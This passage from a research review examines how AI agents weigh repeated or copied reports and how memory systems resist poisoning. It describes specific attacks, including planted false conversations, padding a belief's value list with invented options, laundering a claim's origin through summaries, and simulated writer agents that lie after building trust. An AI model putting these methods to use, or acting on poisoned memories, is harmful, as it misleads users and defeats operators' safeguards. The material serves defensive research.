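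Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success with training. They kept a frozen copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, as a teacher that received each conflict without repetition. A trainable copy received one of the tables twice and learned to give the teacher's answer anyway. A smaller part of the training kept its other answers close to the teacher's. The training cases used newspapers and private individuals, while the tests used government agencies and social media.

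With this training and a prompt about credibility, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a claim from a government source was compared with a claim with no source. The model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, which is 72.5% of its original size. Against social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

These tests measure consistency and have no exact answer to compare with, so they can't show whether the trained model gives a second, independent witness enough weight. The models also had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate tables would have worked in such a simple setting. Duplicates are harder to recognise on the real web.

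The way a program divides text into records can have a similar effect. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, ran 104,402 trials on six models. In their central test, four small models received the same 160 words supporting an answer, in the same order, as either one record or four. Splitting text from one document into four records raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

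Part of this effect came from the extra headers and labels that four records need. When the researchers used six slots in every prompt and varied only how many held the text, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points but stayed positive in all 16 comparisons.

The direction of the effect was less predictable in a test on fictional products. Four records restated the same marketing brief in different genres, so none was an exact copy of another. Presenting them separately raised the campaign's influence by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 in Mistral-7B. The order of the records mattered even more. In a companion test with four independent sources, reversing the order changed Qwen3-8B's result from +41 points to −50. A developer therefore can't correct for repetition by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's answer.

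Liu and colleagues recommend grouping records by origin before giving them to the model. Within each group, a program removes copies but keeps different facts, and each group then makes one limited contribution. Recording only the number of groups isn't enough, because two groups of two records can combine different facts depending on which records belong together. The scheme still treats each group as one unit, so it doesn't give several partly dependent reports the partial credit they should get.

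### Doubt about the source and doubt about copying

An agent may be unsure how reliable a source is or whether two reports have the same origin. Each doubt should reduce the weight of repeated reports, but by a different amount and for a different reason.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian model that counts each observation once and treats the source's reliability as unknown. The model starts with equal weight on every reliability from 0 to 1 and updates on the source's record. After three correct measurements and one wrong one, the source's expected reliability is two thirds. Several new observations from that source are separate evidence about the claim, but they all depend on the same uncertain reliability.

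The next table compares this with doubt about copying, showing how much agreeing reports multiply the odds of a claim. In the copying column, reliability is known to be two thirds, and there is a 50% chance that all later reports copy the first.

| Agreeing reports | Separate observations, reliability known | Separate observations, three right and one wrong on record | Even chance of copying | Certain copies |
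|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 26 | 2.05 | 2 |

An agent that doubts a source's reliability learns more slowly, but each new observation still helps. If the agent suspects copying, ten agreeing reports are weaker evidence than three. Ten independent observations that are each right two thirds of the time would all agree less than 2% of the time, so perfect agreement suggests copying.

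The remedies also differ. If the source's record grew to 399 correct measurements and 199 wrong ones, ten separate observations would multiply the odds by more than 900 instead of 26. A longer record would not change the copying column, where the agent already knows the reliability and needs to find out who copied whom. An agent that lowers its trust in the source because it suspects copying will undervalue that source's next genuine observation.

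Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to use information about where reports came from. Their artificial prompts linked each report to the earlier ones it relied on and indicated whether it contained a new observation. The training rewarded a model for keeping its answer when a report only relayed old evidence, and for adjusting its answer by the right amount when a report contained a new observation, however many relays had come before.

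The comparison models were trained on the same cases, but only to give the right probability for individual prompts. After eight relays with no new evidence, their log-odds had drifted by about 1.0 and 1.1 on average. A drift of 1.0 would move a belief from 0.5 to about 0.73. The new training cut the drift to about 0.1. It also reduced errors in reacting to new evidence by 41% in Qwen and 44% in Phi.

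A model could avoid drift by ignoring everything, so the researchers also tested whether models distinguished a relay from a new observation by the same author with the same result. The comparison models showed only 3% and 7% of the correct difference between the two, while models given the new training showed 78% and 77%. Some of this advantage may come from extra practice, because the new method used 13 versions of each case and the comparison method used seven.

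Copies can also return to the agent that produced them. Huang and colleagues simulated people who repeated a model's answers back to it, more often when it sounded confident. After three rounds, the new training had reduced drift and errors by 65% to 77% in Qwen and by 79% to 91% in Phi. A simple formula determined how the simulated people behaved, so the simulation doesn't show how often such loops occur in practice. But an agent with a lasting memory is vulnerable to them, because it can't tell from a stored probability which observations have already gone into it.

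In these tests, the model could read in the prompt which reports were copies. An agent often has to work this out itself, and Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how well it can do so from text alone. Two identical posts about MongoDB may come from two people who each checked the database, or from one who checked and another who copied the first. Since the text is the same either way, no method that uses only the text can be right in both cases.

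The text of the records can still give clues to a shared origin. On the fictional marketing campaigns, tools that look for identical or nearly identical wording missed every group of records with a shared origin. A program that compared the meaning of sentences separated the groups correctly, although the researchers had written the records from templates that made this easier. Comparing meaning could also mistake independent witnesses for copies, since they will tell similar stories about the same event.

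## An AI agent's memory that caps confidence by origin

The text of a report often doesn't show where it came from, but an agent's software can record the channel when the report arrives. Nous, the memory system in which Singh tested the forged MongoDB statements, uses such a record to limit how far a report can move a belief.

Nous keeps one probability distribution for each attribute of each person or thing. For a company's database, it might hold 0.6 for PostgreSQL, 0.3 for MongoDB and 0.1 for MySQL. A language model reads each session and extracts statements such as "company, database, MongoDB". For each statement, Nous stores the distribution before and after the update, the time, the supporting text and a measure of surprise. Surprise is −log₂ of the reported value's prior probability, so MongoDB at 0.3 gives 1.7 bits, while a value at 0.01 would give 6.6. A developer can use this log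 to trace every change of belief.

### The update and the decay

Let r be the reliability of a report, here the chance that it is right, and let k be the number of values on the list. Nous first works out how probable the report would be if each value were the true one:

chance of the report if the reported value is true = r

chance of the report if some other value is true = (1 − r) ÷ (k − 1)

Bayes' rule then gives the new distribution:

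new belief in a value = old belief × chance of the report if that value is true ÷ (sum of the same product over all values)

Suppose a report with a reliability of 0.8 names MongoDB. The three products are 0.06 for PostgreSQL, 0.24 for MongoDB and 0.01 for MySQL. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.19, 0.77 and 0.03. If a report names a value that isn't on the list, Nous adds it with a probability of 0.01, rescales the rest and then updates as usual.

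Beliefs that receive no new reports drift towards equal shares:

belief after a time t = λᵗ × old belief + (1 − λᵗ) ÷ k

Here λ is a retention factor between 0 and 1. With two databases and a λ of 0.99 per day, a belief of 0.9 in PostgreSQL falls to 0.80 after 30 days and 0.65 after 100. This decay is sensible for facts that change, but the belief drifts towards 1/k rather than the original prior. If only one company in ten uses MongoDB, the belief in MongoDB should return to 0.1 after years without new evidence, but in Nous it returns to 0.5.

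### When the update makes a difference

In the basic version, every report has a reliability of 0.99. Singh tested this version on three conversations from LoCoMo, the benchmark that the BeliefMem researchers also used. Replacing the Bayesian update with a rule that keeps the newest value did not reduce accuracy. According to Singh, this is because ordinary conversations rarely contain contradictory reports of low reliability.

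The formula supports this explanation. If all reports are equally reliable, each one multiplies the odds of its value by the same factor. If beliefs also start out equal and decay is ignored, Nous simply picks the value with the most reports. When all the reports agree, that is also the newest value.

Nous had mixed results on the full benchmark of ten conversations and 1,540 questions. On questions about time, its answers scored 51.1 for word overlap, against 12.1 for A-MEM, a competing system that links its memories into a graph. On questions that required information from several places, Nous scored 23.5 and A-MEM 45.9. The two systems used different language models, and the update made no difference on the subset, so these scores provide little evidence about how to weigh reports.

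The choice of measure also had a large effect. Nous averaged 32.5 when scored by word overlap and 60.0 when another language model judged the same answers by their meaning. On open-domain questions, the score rose from 10.5 to 62.5 with the model as judge, although the material Nous had retrieved contained fewer than half of the words in the correct answers.

Singh therefore built a second benchmark around contradictory and outdated statements, and estimated each statement's reliability from its wording. Nous scored 100, compared with 67 for keeping the newest value and 90 for a language model that read all the stored statements. Most of the advantage came from resisting noise. But when Singh inverted the confidence cues, so that the wording was misleading, Nous scored 0. The benchmark shows that the update works when the agent can estimate reliability well, which it can do from wording only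 if the wording matches the truth.

### A cap set by the channel

Since an attacker can choose the wording, Singh gives each channel a maximum:

reliability of a report = the smaller of (reliability of its channel) and (reliability suggested by its wording)

| Report | Channel | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident web page | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Confident colleague | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
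| Hesitant colleague | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Wording can then lower a report's reliability but can't raise it above the channel's. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, had already recommended tracking provenance as a defence against memory poisoning. Singh adds a specific rule and some measurements of its effects.

The main test set four trusted reports of a true value against many false ones from an untrusted channel. With the cap, the attack never succeeded, even with 50 false reports. It succeeded every time against simpler memories, and a version of Nous that relied on wording failed after a single false report.

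*Memory Security & Trust*, the documentation for another agent-memory framework, gives a similar formula:

effective confidence = the smaller of (stated confidence) and (trust level × the larger of 0.5 and (1 − correction rate))

An agent with a good record has a trust level of 0.9. If others correct 30% of its facts, its confidence cap falls to 0.63, but further corrections can't push it below 0.45. An agent needs explicit permission to correct another agent's facts, which makes it harder for an attacker to discredit an honest agent. Human operators have a trust level of 1, so the cap doesn't protect against a false claim that an operator passes on.

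### What the cap costs

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that attack success is an incomplete measure of a defence because it leaves out how much the defence harms performance when nobody is attacking. In Nous, the cap reduced accuracy from 100% to 54% when true corrections came from a low-trust channel. A user who mentions a change of employer in an unverified email may have to repeat it through a more trusted channel before the agent believes it.

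*CAPTURE* (2026) studies the same trade-off in agents that remember users' preferences. Trusting memory makes an agent easy to manipulate, but distrusting it stops the agent from learning, and the paper argues that no fixed rule about recency or provenance solves both problems. Its method uses the sequence of events to estimate whether a memory is authentic. This improved both security and learning, but most of the gain came from training the system to track changes over time. An ordinary Transformer, the standard design for language models, achieved that gain too. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, the method had no clear advantage over a provenance filter.

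Singh's tests of reliability and poisoning used artificial data. The attacker only asserted a different value, so the results don't extend to attacks that hide a trigger in stored text or insert false reasoning steps. The cap also depends on "taint tracking", which keeps the origin label attached when a trusted tool passes on untrusted information. Singh describes taint tracking but doesn't implement it.

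### Why one confident lie was enough

The paper doesn't explain why the wording-based version failed after one false report, and its formula suggests that more would be needed. If there are two possible values and the four true reports each have a reliability of 0.9, they multiply the odds of the true value by 9⁴, or 6,561. A false report with a reliability of 0.96 multiplies the odds of the false value by 24, so an attacker would need three to outweigh the true reports. If the false value is new and enters the list with a probability of 0.01, the attacker would need two.

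The scorer may have given the true reports lower scores. If their wording was plain and each scored below about 0.69, one lie scored at 0.96 would outweigh all four.

A longer list of possible values is a less likely cause. With six values, one confident lie about a new value would multiply its odds by 120, enough to overcome a starting probability of 0.01. But 50 false reports capped at 0.2 would then also have been enough to get the false value accepted, and in the capped version they were not. Singh also reports that the defence is safe only while the untrusted channel's reliability stays below 0.5, which is the limit the formula gives for two values.

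### The neutral point

The cap doesn't by itself determine whether a low-trust report supports its claim. A report multiplies the odds of its value against any other by:

factor = r × (k − 1) ÷ (1 − r)

The factor is 1 when r = 1/k, because a source that picks one of k values at random is right 1/k of the time. This neutral reliability is 0.5 for two values and 0.1 for ten. A report from a source with lower reliability counts against the claim it makes.

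The next table was calculated from the printed formula, not taken from Singh's experiments. An agent starts with equal beliefs and receives four trusted reports of the truth at 0.9. The table shows how many reports at 0.2 it would then take for another value to overtake the truth. In the last column, the belief first decays for 30 days with a λ of 0.99 per day.

| Values on the list | Factor at 0.2 | Reports needed to overturn the truth | After 30 days of decay |
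|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 7 repeating the truth | 2 repeating the truth |
| 3 | 0.5 | 17 repeating the truth | 4 repeating the truth |
| 5 | 1 | None can | None can |
| 6 | 1.25 | 69 naming the same false value | 13 naming the same false value |
| 10 | 2.25 | 22 naming the same false value | 5 naming the same false value |
| 20 | 4.75 | 14 naming the same false value | 3 naming the same false value |

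With only two possible values, false reports at 0.2 make the agent more certain of the truth, so an attack like the one in Singh's test would fail however many reports the attacker sent. But seven web pages that correctly name PostgreSQL would lower the agent's belief in it from 0.9998 to 0.29. This could happen without an attacker, since accurate web pages often repeat each other.

Trusted sources can have the same effect. A colleague whose hesitant wording scores 0.25 gets a reliability of 0.25, whatever the channel's cap. If there are two possible databases, the remark "I think it may be MongoDB now" divides the odds of MongoDB by three, lowering its probability from 0.1 to about 0.04. A listener would normally take the remark as weak evidence for MongoDB.

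With more than five values, low-trust reports count in favour of their claims, and enough of them can outweigh the trusted ones. Decay makes this much easier because it erases most of the advantage that trusted reports give the truth. Before the decay, four trusted reports make the truth 43 million times as probable as each of its nine rivals. Thirty days later, it is only about 29 times as probable.

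An attacker can also lengthen the list. Suppose the list starts with only PostgreSQL and MongoDB, and the agent has received four trusted reports of PostgreSQL. Seven web pages each name a different invented database, which brings the list to nine. Six more pages then name an eighth invented database, which enters at 0.01 as the tenth value. Each of those six reports multiplies its odds by 2.25, and after the sixth the invented database overtakes PostgreSQL. The attack takes 13 reports, whereas 50 reports naming MongoDB would have failed. More trusted reports of PostgreSQL wouldn't help, because a new value always enters at 0.01, however strong the existing belief is. A fixed list of acceptable databases would block this attack.

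### Removing the reversal

Setting a floor on reliability is a simple way to stop reports from counting against their own claims. The agent would raise any reliability below 1/k to 1/k, where a report has no effect. With two to five values, however, the agent would then ignore every report with a reliability of 0.2, including the true ones. The printed formula has no such floor. Singh describes the code as public, but the paper gives no address for it, so it is unclear whether the software adds one.

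Discounting keeps some of that information. Let s be the chance that the source is informative, here 0.2, and let u be the overall chance that the source is uninformative and happens to name the value anyway. Then:

factor = (s + u) ÷ u

This factor is above 1 whenever s is above 0. For s = 0.2 and an uninformative source that picks each value with equal probability, the factor is 1.5 with two values, 2.5 with six and 3.5 with ten. Seven correct web pages now strengthen a true belief, and adding a name to the list can't turn a report from evidence against a claim into evidence for it. However, lies also count in favour of their claims, and with two values, 22 independent lies would overturn the four trusted reports.

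*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives a more general condition for a choice between two states. The agent believes with probability τ that a source works as described, and otherwise falls back on its own idea of how the source behaves. A report supports its claim if:

τ ÷ (1 − τ) × (chance of the report if the claim is true − chance if it is false, for a source that works as described) > (chance if the claim is false − chance if it is true, under the fallback)

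If the fallback source guesses, the right-hand side is 0, so any trust τ above 0 is enough when the described source is informative. If the fallback source always asserts the opposite of the truth and the described source is always right, τ must be above one half. Nous makes this second assumption when it rates a report with two possible values at 0.2, because it treats the other 80% as lies.

Three months after the first paper, Singh (2026), in *Nous*, modelled reports by discounting, with an unknown background distribution for the answers of uninformative sources. But the paper uses this model to compare memory policies and leaves the production system's update unchanged.

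### Old reports and copies

The cap limits the weight of each report but doesn't check whether reports are independent. Singh's October paper simulated a fact that sometimes changed, with four rounds of reports from several sources. In some versions, sources copied each other immediately or with a delay. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method identified the current value, averaged over three runs.

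| Method | Independent reports | Copies | Delayed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest arrival | 74.8 | 68.4 | 58.3 |
| Nous | 77.9 | 67.7 | 55.8 |
| Nous, counting each origin once per round | 77.9 | 74.5 | 73.8 |
| Majority of the current round | 89.5 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Hidden Markov model that allows for dependent sources | 93.7 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

With delayed copies, Nous did slightly worse than a memory that kept whatever arrived last. Counting each origin once recovered most of the loss. Even with independent reports, Nous was nearly 12 points behind a majority vote that ignored all earlier rounds, which suggests it gave outdated evidence too much weight. The hidden Markov model estimates how often the fact changes and how the sources' reports relate to it and to each other. It was the most accurate of these methods in every condition, though it had the advantage of training on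 4,000 similar histories.

Counting each origin once doesn't identify the most accurate source. In simulated mazes, an agent had to remember an object from noisy reports and later choose the matching branch. In the smallest maze, Nous succeeded 61% of the time, and 76% when it counted each origin once. A policy that used only the first source succeeded 84% of the time, because Singh had made that source the most accurate.

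### Choosing a memory without knowing the reliabilities

A developer who doesn't know the reliabilities may still want to know whether a new memory policy is better than the old one. Comparing both with later reports is risky if those reports have a bias. Suppose uninformative sources usually name MongoDB. A policy that answers "MongoDB" more often will agree with more reports even if it is less accurate. Singh separates the two effects:

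expected gain in agreement = s × true gain in accuracy + sum over all values of (u for that value × change in the share of answers naming it)

The second term is zero if the new policy gives each answer exactly as often as the old one. The October paper therefore selects sets of changes that balance. If 20 records change from PostgreSQL to MongoDB, 20 others must change from MongoDB to PostgreSQL, either directly or through a chain of other databases. The expected gain in agreement then has the same sign as the true gain, and the developer doesn't need to know s or the background distribution.

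Singh tested this on 1,000 human-written dialogues about hotels, restaurants and attractions, using simulated reports as the check. The alternative policy, which read the whole dialogue, was on average 7.3 percentage points more accurate than Nous. Balancing kept only 2.3 of those points because it discarded many good changes. But it approved none of the 6,300 harmful proposals, while approving 4,196 of the 6,300 beneficial ones. A simple test of agreement with the reports approved 1,959 of the harmful ones. The method requires s to be above 0, so it doesn't cover sources that do worse than guessing.

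The paper also proves that learning a good policy can take much less data than estimating a source's reliability. In one family of models, when the link between successive states is half as strong, learning a good policy takes about 4 times as many records, while estimating the source's reliability takes about 16 times as many.

An agent that can check some answers can learn reliabilities from them instead of fixing a number for each channel. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), two language models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, estimated the reliability of six other models that acted as advisers. As the share of misleading information rose, the advisers' accuracy and the estimates both fell, but the estimates didn't match the actual accuracy. Under Nous's formula, such errors matter most near the neutral point. With two possible values, a source that is right 55% of the time should multiply the odds of its claim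 by 1.22. If the agent rates it at 45%, each report multiplies the odds by 0.82, so true reports move the belief away from the truth.

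## False statements in stored memory: adding trust to a score, and losing track of origin

Nous keeps a probability for each fact, but many agents store passages of text and search them to answer questions. Such an agent's trust in a source affects which passages it reads before answering.

*Utility Under Attack*, by Arulnidhi Karunanidhi, measures how false statements affect a memory of this kind. It tests Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company publishes, on LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers to questions in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short, ordinary-sounding conversations that gave a wrong answer. One said that the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the correct number was 20. These 360 conversations made up 1.2% of the memory, but they cut the agent's accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300.

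### Why screening missed the lies

Aegis screens every passage before storing it. In its strongest configuration, the screen caught 83% of the malicious instructions in one test set and flagged only 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words, but it rejected none of the 360 false passages.

The screen checks for things like commands to the model and leaked passwords, and a false statement needn't contain either. "The database is MongoDB" reads the same whether it is true or false. To tell the difference, a program would need a separate record of which database the company uses, and the agent could then use that record instead of the memory.

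A screen could judge the plausibility of each new statement's content by comparing it with what the agent already believes. This would catch some lies, but it would also delay true reports that something has changed, and it couldn't help with questions the agent has no beliefs about yet.

### Adding trust to similarity

Since the lies get into the memory, Aegis has to deal with them when it searches. It ranks passages by a weighted sum:

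score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms

Similarity measures how close a passage's meaning is to the question. Trust depends only on the channel the passage came from, with 0 for a web page and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. When the two are added, enough similarity can make up for a lack of trust, whereas under the minimum or the product a passage with zero trust would always score zero.

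Suppose a lie from an untrusted channel competes with a true passage from the user's conversations, and the smaller terms are equal. The lie ranks higher if w_s × (its similarity) is greater than w_s × (the true passage's similarity) + w_t × 0.7. Rearranging gives the advantage in similarity that the lie needs:

margin = 0.7 × w_t ÷ w_s

The lies resembled the questions so closely that they had an advantage of 0.32 over the true evidence.

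| Setting | w_s | w_t | Margin | Lie ranked first | Share of results that were lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ignored | – | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 0.300 |
| Shipped with Aegis | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 87% | 20% | 0.317 |
| Corrected | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.544 | 2% | 8.8% | 0.475 |

The shipped setting made no statistically detectable difference, because the lies' advantage of 0.32 was much larger than the margin of 0.175. The corrected setting moved the lies out of first place, but the agent reads 15 passages for each question, and enough of those were still lies to keep accuracy far below the original 0.850.

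### When the truth arrives by an untrusted channel

In these tests, only the lies carried the untrusted label, so Karunanidhi built two more versions of the memory. One also labelled about a fifth of the harmless passages as untrusted. The corrected setting still raised accuracy there, from 0.317 to 0.700. However, none of those harmless passages contained an answer, so excluding them also removed distractions.

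The other version contained no lies, but the true evidence had come through an untrusted channel. With trust ignored, accuracy was 0.858. With the corrected setting it was 0.042, because the evidence didn't appear in the search results for any of the 120 questions. The agent declined to answer 96% of them, which is at least safer than answering wrongly.

The formula explains the collapse. A trusted passage gets a bonus of 0.7 × 0.35, or 0.245, while similarity can contribute at most 0.45. Even an untrusted passage that matched the question perfectly would therefore rank below any trusted passage with a similarity above about 0.46. A long history of conversations on related topics contains many such trusted passages.

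Under the corrected setting, honest evidence thus did worse than lies with the same label. The lies still made up 8.8% of the search results because their wording matched the questions, while the honest evidence made up none.

*Utility Under Attack* concludes that no weight would work, because an attacker can gain an advantage about as large as the ordinary differences in similarity between passages. This inference is reasonable, but the paper tested only two weights. Setting w_t to about 0.28 and leaving w_s at 0.60 would give a margin just above 0.32, but nobody has measured how much honest evidence would survive it.

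The paper instead proposes a quota limiting how many search results can come from untrusted channels. Honest passages would then keep some places, however low their trust. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested this. The lies already took only three of the 15 places, so a quota of three would let them all in. If the most similar passages filled the quota first, lies would also push out honest passages from untrusted channels.

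### How a report loses its origin

Any defence based on channels fails if the agent forgets which channel a report came through. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways this can happen:

- The agent summarises a web page in its own words, and its software records the summary as the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool passes on text from outside, which then looks like the tool's own output.
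- Several untrusted passages agree, and the software mistakes their agreement for independent confirmation.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that people can also remember a claim while misremembering its source. Psychologists have found a related "sleeper effect", in which a claim from a low-credibility source keeps its influence after people forget who made it.

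Software can lose track of a statement's origin even without an attacker. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks about a fictional employee's promotion. Both products rewrote every remark as a firm statement that the employee had administrator access. A simpler store that kept the original words never did this. Agents given these firm statements usually granted access, whether the statement named a user, an official system or nobody as its source. The more capable models stopped granting access when the memory kept the word "probably", a hedge that the products' rewriting had removed.

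Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured the loss of origin across seven language models and seven ways of writing memories. They gave each combination the same claim in two versions, one made by the user and one from a source that had no right to decide the matter, such as a third party's report about the user. When the claim came from the weaker source, the systems dropped it 74.0% of the time, kept it with its proper status 8.2% of the time, and stored it with too much authority 17.8% of the time. They therefore gave too much authority to about two thirds of the weaker-source claims they kept. Systems made this error in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one kept none of the claims.

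The researchers then tested how agents acted on such memories. When nothing indicated a memory's origin, agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases. Mentioning the source in the sentence reduced this only to 40.5%, but storing the origin's authority as a separate label reduced it to 5.8%. In a test that ran from conversation to action, a model assigned the labels automatically, and forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to 0 while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%. The labels show what a memory may be used for, and a claim with a low label can still be true.

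### Passing low trust on to summaries

An agent can keep track of a summary's origin by recording every source behind it. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets a summary's source trust to the minimum trust among the recorded sources it draws on, directly or through other summaries.

MAP-Graph then multiplies this value by several others, including penalties for untrusted, private or withdrawn sources, and ranks passages by similarity × trust. Multiplication has no fixed margin like the one in Aegis. A passage with a quarter of another's trust needs four times the similarity to rank equally. Since similarity can't exceed 1, a low-trust passage can outrank a trusted one only if the trusted one hardly fits the question.

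On 2,700 artificial tasks, poisoned memories never led to an unsafe action under MAP-Graph. In the tasks designed to test poisoning, they did so 36.4% of the time in a comparison system that looked only at each passage's own labels. The protection came mainly from MAP-Graph's final check before each action, rather than from its ranking. With the ranking on but the check off, poisoned memories led to unsafe actions 34.9% of the time. With the check on but the trust calculation off, they still never did, although unsafe actions of all kinds rose from 1.5% to 8.6%.

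Taking the minimum is cautious, but it can waste good evidence. One weak web page lowers trust in a summary that also draws on nine good sources. If the agent keeps summarising its own summaries, low trust will spread through its memory.

### Three theorems about authority

Louck asks what it would take to stop untrusted text from causing a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings. In Louck's model, software outside the language model records each memory's origin. An untrusted memory may lead to such an action only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm the relevant detail, or if the user approves that particular action. A program checked every state the model can reach and established three results:

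- **Judging by content or recorded history is not enough.** If a rule relies on what a memory says, or on a history that rewriting can erase, an attacker can get around it.
- **The origin must be fixed at the start.** If the software doesn't bind the origin to the memory when it stores it, the system can fail.
- **Fixed origins with independent confirmation are enough.** The full rule held in all 3,270 reachable states.

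The checked model is small, with three memories, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. Louck extends the third result to larger systems with an argument that is only partly machine-checked. All the results assume that the software identifies every channel correctly and that the attacker can't forge the user's approval. The first result shows only that a failure is possible, so Louck used a benchmark to measure how often it happens.

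The benchmark ran eight language models with five kinds of defence. The figures are percentages.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded after the origin was hidden | Confirmed honest actions allowed | Unconfirmed honest actions allowed without asking the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust score based on content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Record of what each memory derives from | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
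| Controls that assume the memory is clean | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Louck's rule | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The zeros for Louck's rule are partly a matter of definition, because if the labels are right, the software refuses every unconfirmed action that relies on untrusted text, whatever the language model outputs. The benchmark shows that the software applies the rule correctly and still allows confirmed actions. A test with mem0 is more informative because mem0 rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of cases without the defence and in none with it, since the software kept the origin labels outside the text that mem0 rewrote.

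Louck also implemented the competing defences, and some of their failures depend on design choices. For example, the derivation record treated memories of unclear origin as trusted. When Louck reversed this choice in a smaller test, the success rate of attacks that relied on summarising fell from 78% to 0%. Attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, and the stricter version blocked every honest action whose origin was unclear.

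### Two independent confirmations

Under Louck's rule, untrusted web pages can't authorise an action, no matter how many there are. This prevents an attacker from exploiting language models' susceptibility to repetition. But it also means that ten people who each checked the database can't authorise a change if they all reported through untrusted channels.

A rule that accepts any claim after two confirmations ignores how plausible the claim was to begin with, so an agent that follows it will be wrong more often about unlikely claims. Suppose two independent sources, each right 90% of the time, confirm a claim. Together they multiply its odds by 81. This raises a claim with a starting probability of 0.1 to 0.90, but one that started at 0.01 reaches only 0.45.

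The rule works better against an attacker who controls a trusted source. If two sources each have a 1% chance of being compromised, and those chances are independent, the chance that both are compromised is one in 10,000. But if both rely on the same supplier and an attacker compromises it, the second confirmation adds no protection.

Louck tested this with three models. Attacks never succeeded with one compromised source, but succeeded 67% of the time with two, even if the two were independent. When the two sources shared an administrative domain, such as the same supplier, the software could count them as one and reduce the success rate to 0. Requiring three confirmations also stopped attacks with two compromised sources, but more honest actions would need the user's approval. Louck recommends requiring two confirmations for routine actions that can be undone and at least three for large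 payments or changes to permissions.

Kwon's experiments also support looking for a second source. Agents that had to grant or refuse access from one stored claim made many mistakes. Telling them to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but the agents then refused to decide even when the memory was correct. When three of the models could check a staff directory, they made the right decision every time. The directory was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the second source is also wrong or out of date.

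### Trust learned from conduct

Channel labels treat every web page alike, whether or not its earlier claims were true. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) instead gives each agent that writes to a shared memory a trust score, which rises with consistent statements and falls with contradictions, flagged content and unusual bursts of activity. Agents whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write to the memory or delete from it.

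In Bhardwaj's simulations, each agent started at 0.667 and performed 200 operations.

| Behaviour | Trust at the end |
|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.945 |
| False throughout | 0.048 |
| Honest for 100 operations, then false | 0.249 |

The agent that turned dishonest had reached a trust of 0.902 before its first lie, and its trust eventually fell below 0.3. If trust is the share of all evidence that is good and every lie counts equally, the published figures imply that its good record would let it tell about 77 lies before it lost write access, compared with about 19 for an agent that lied from the start. Blocking an agent doesn't remove the lies it has already stored, but SuperLocalMemory records who wrote each memory, so a user could find them.

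In the Aegis test, 360 false passages, only three per question, were enough to ruin a memory, so 77 lies could do a lot of harm before the block takes effect. The simulation also assumes that the system notices the lies. A false claim about something not yet in the memory contradicts nothing, and could even increase the system's trust in its author because it counts as consistent.

The system can also lower its trust in honest agents for reporting changes. In the paper's list of signals, a consistent statement adds 0.01 to trust and a contradictory one subtracts 0.02. If only these signals count, an agent loses trust when more than a third of its statements contradict the memory, even if the memory is out of date. As with witnesses, the remedy is to judge agents only on facts that the system can check independently.

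New agents start with trust well above 0.3, so they get the benefit of the doubt. The paper's description of the system gives an even higher starting trust, 1.0, and a different formula from the one in the simulations. High starting trust helps honest newcomers, but an attacker who can create new agents can also exploit it.

### Trust scores based on content

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a score based mainly on content, using an agent that answered questions about medical records. Before the agent could store an exchange, a language model judged whether the answer was relevant and its code safe, and further checks screened for wrong answers and known signs of poisoning. The resulting score determined whether the exchange was stored in memory.

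The outcome depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, no exchange scored above 0.4, and the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rejected 69 and stored 82, each with a perfect score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were malicious, so only about a third of the exchanges with a perfect score were harmless.

The researchers call this a "confidence filter" because it let in whatever the model gave high confidence. The system was supposed to apply a second filter when it searched its memory, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 that filter would have removed none of the malicious exchanges. Both models are old, and newer ones may judge content better, but even a very good model can't tell from the text alone that a plain statement is false.

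### Protecting beliefs or protecting actions

These systems intervene at different points, so they treat a true report from a low-trust source differently. Suppose a web page correctly says that the company has moved to MongoDB.

| System | What it mainly protects | What happens to the true report |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, corrected weight | What the agent reads, and so what it believes | The agent stores it but probably never sees it again |
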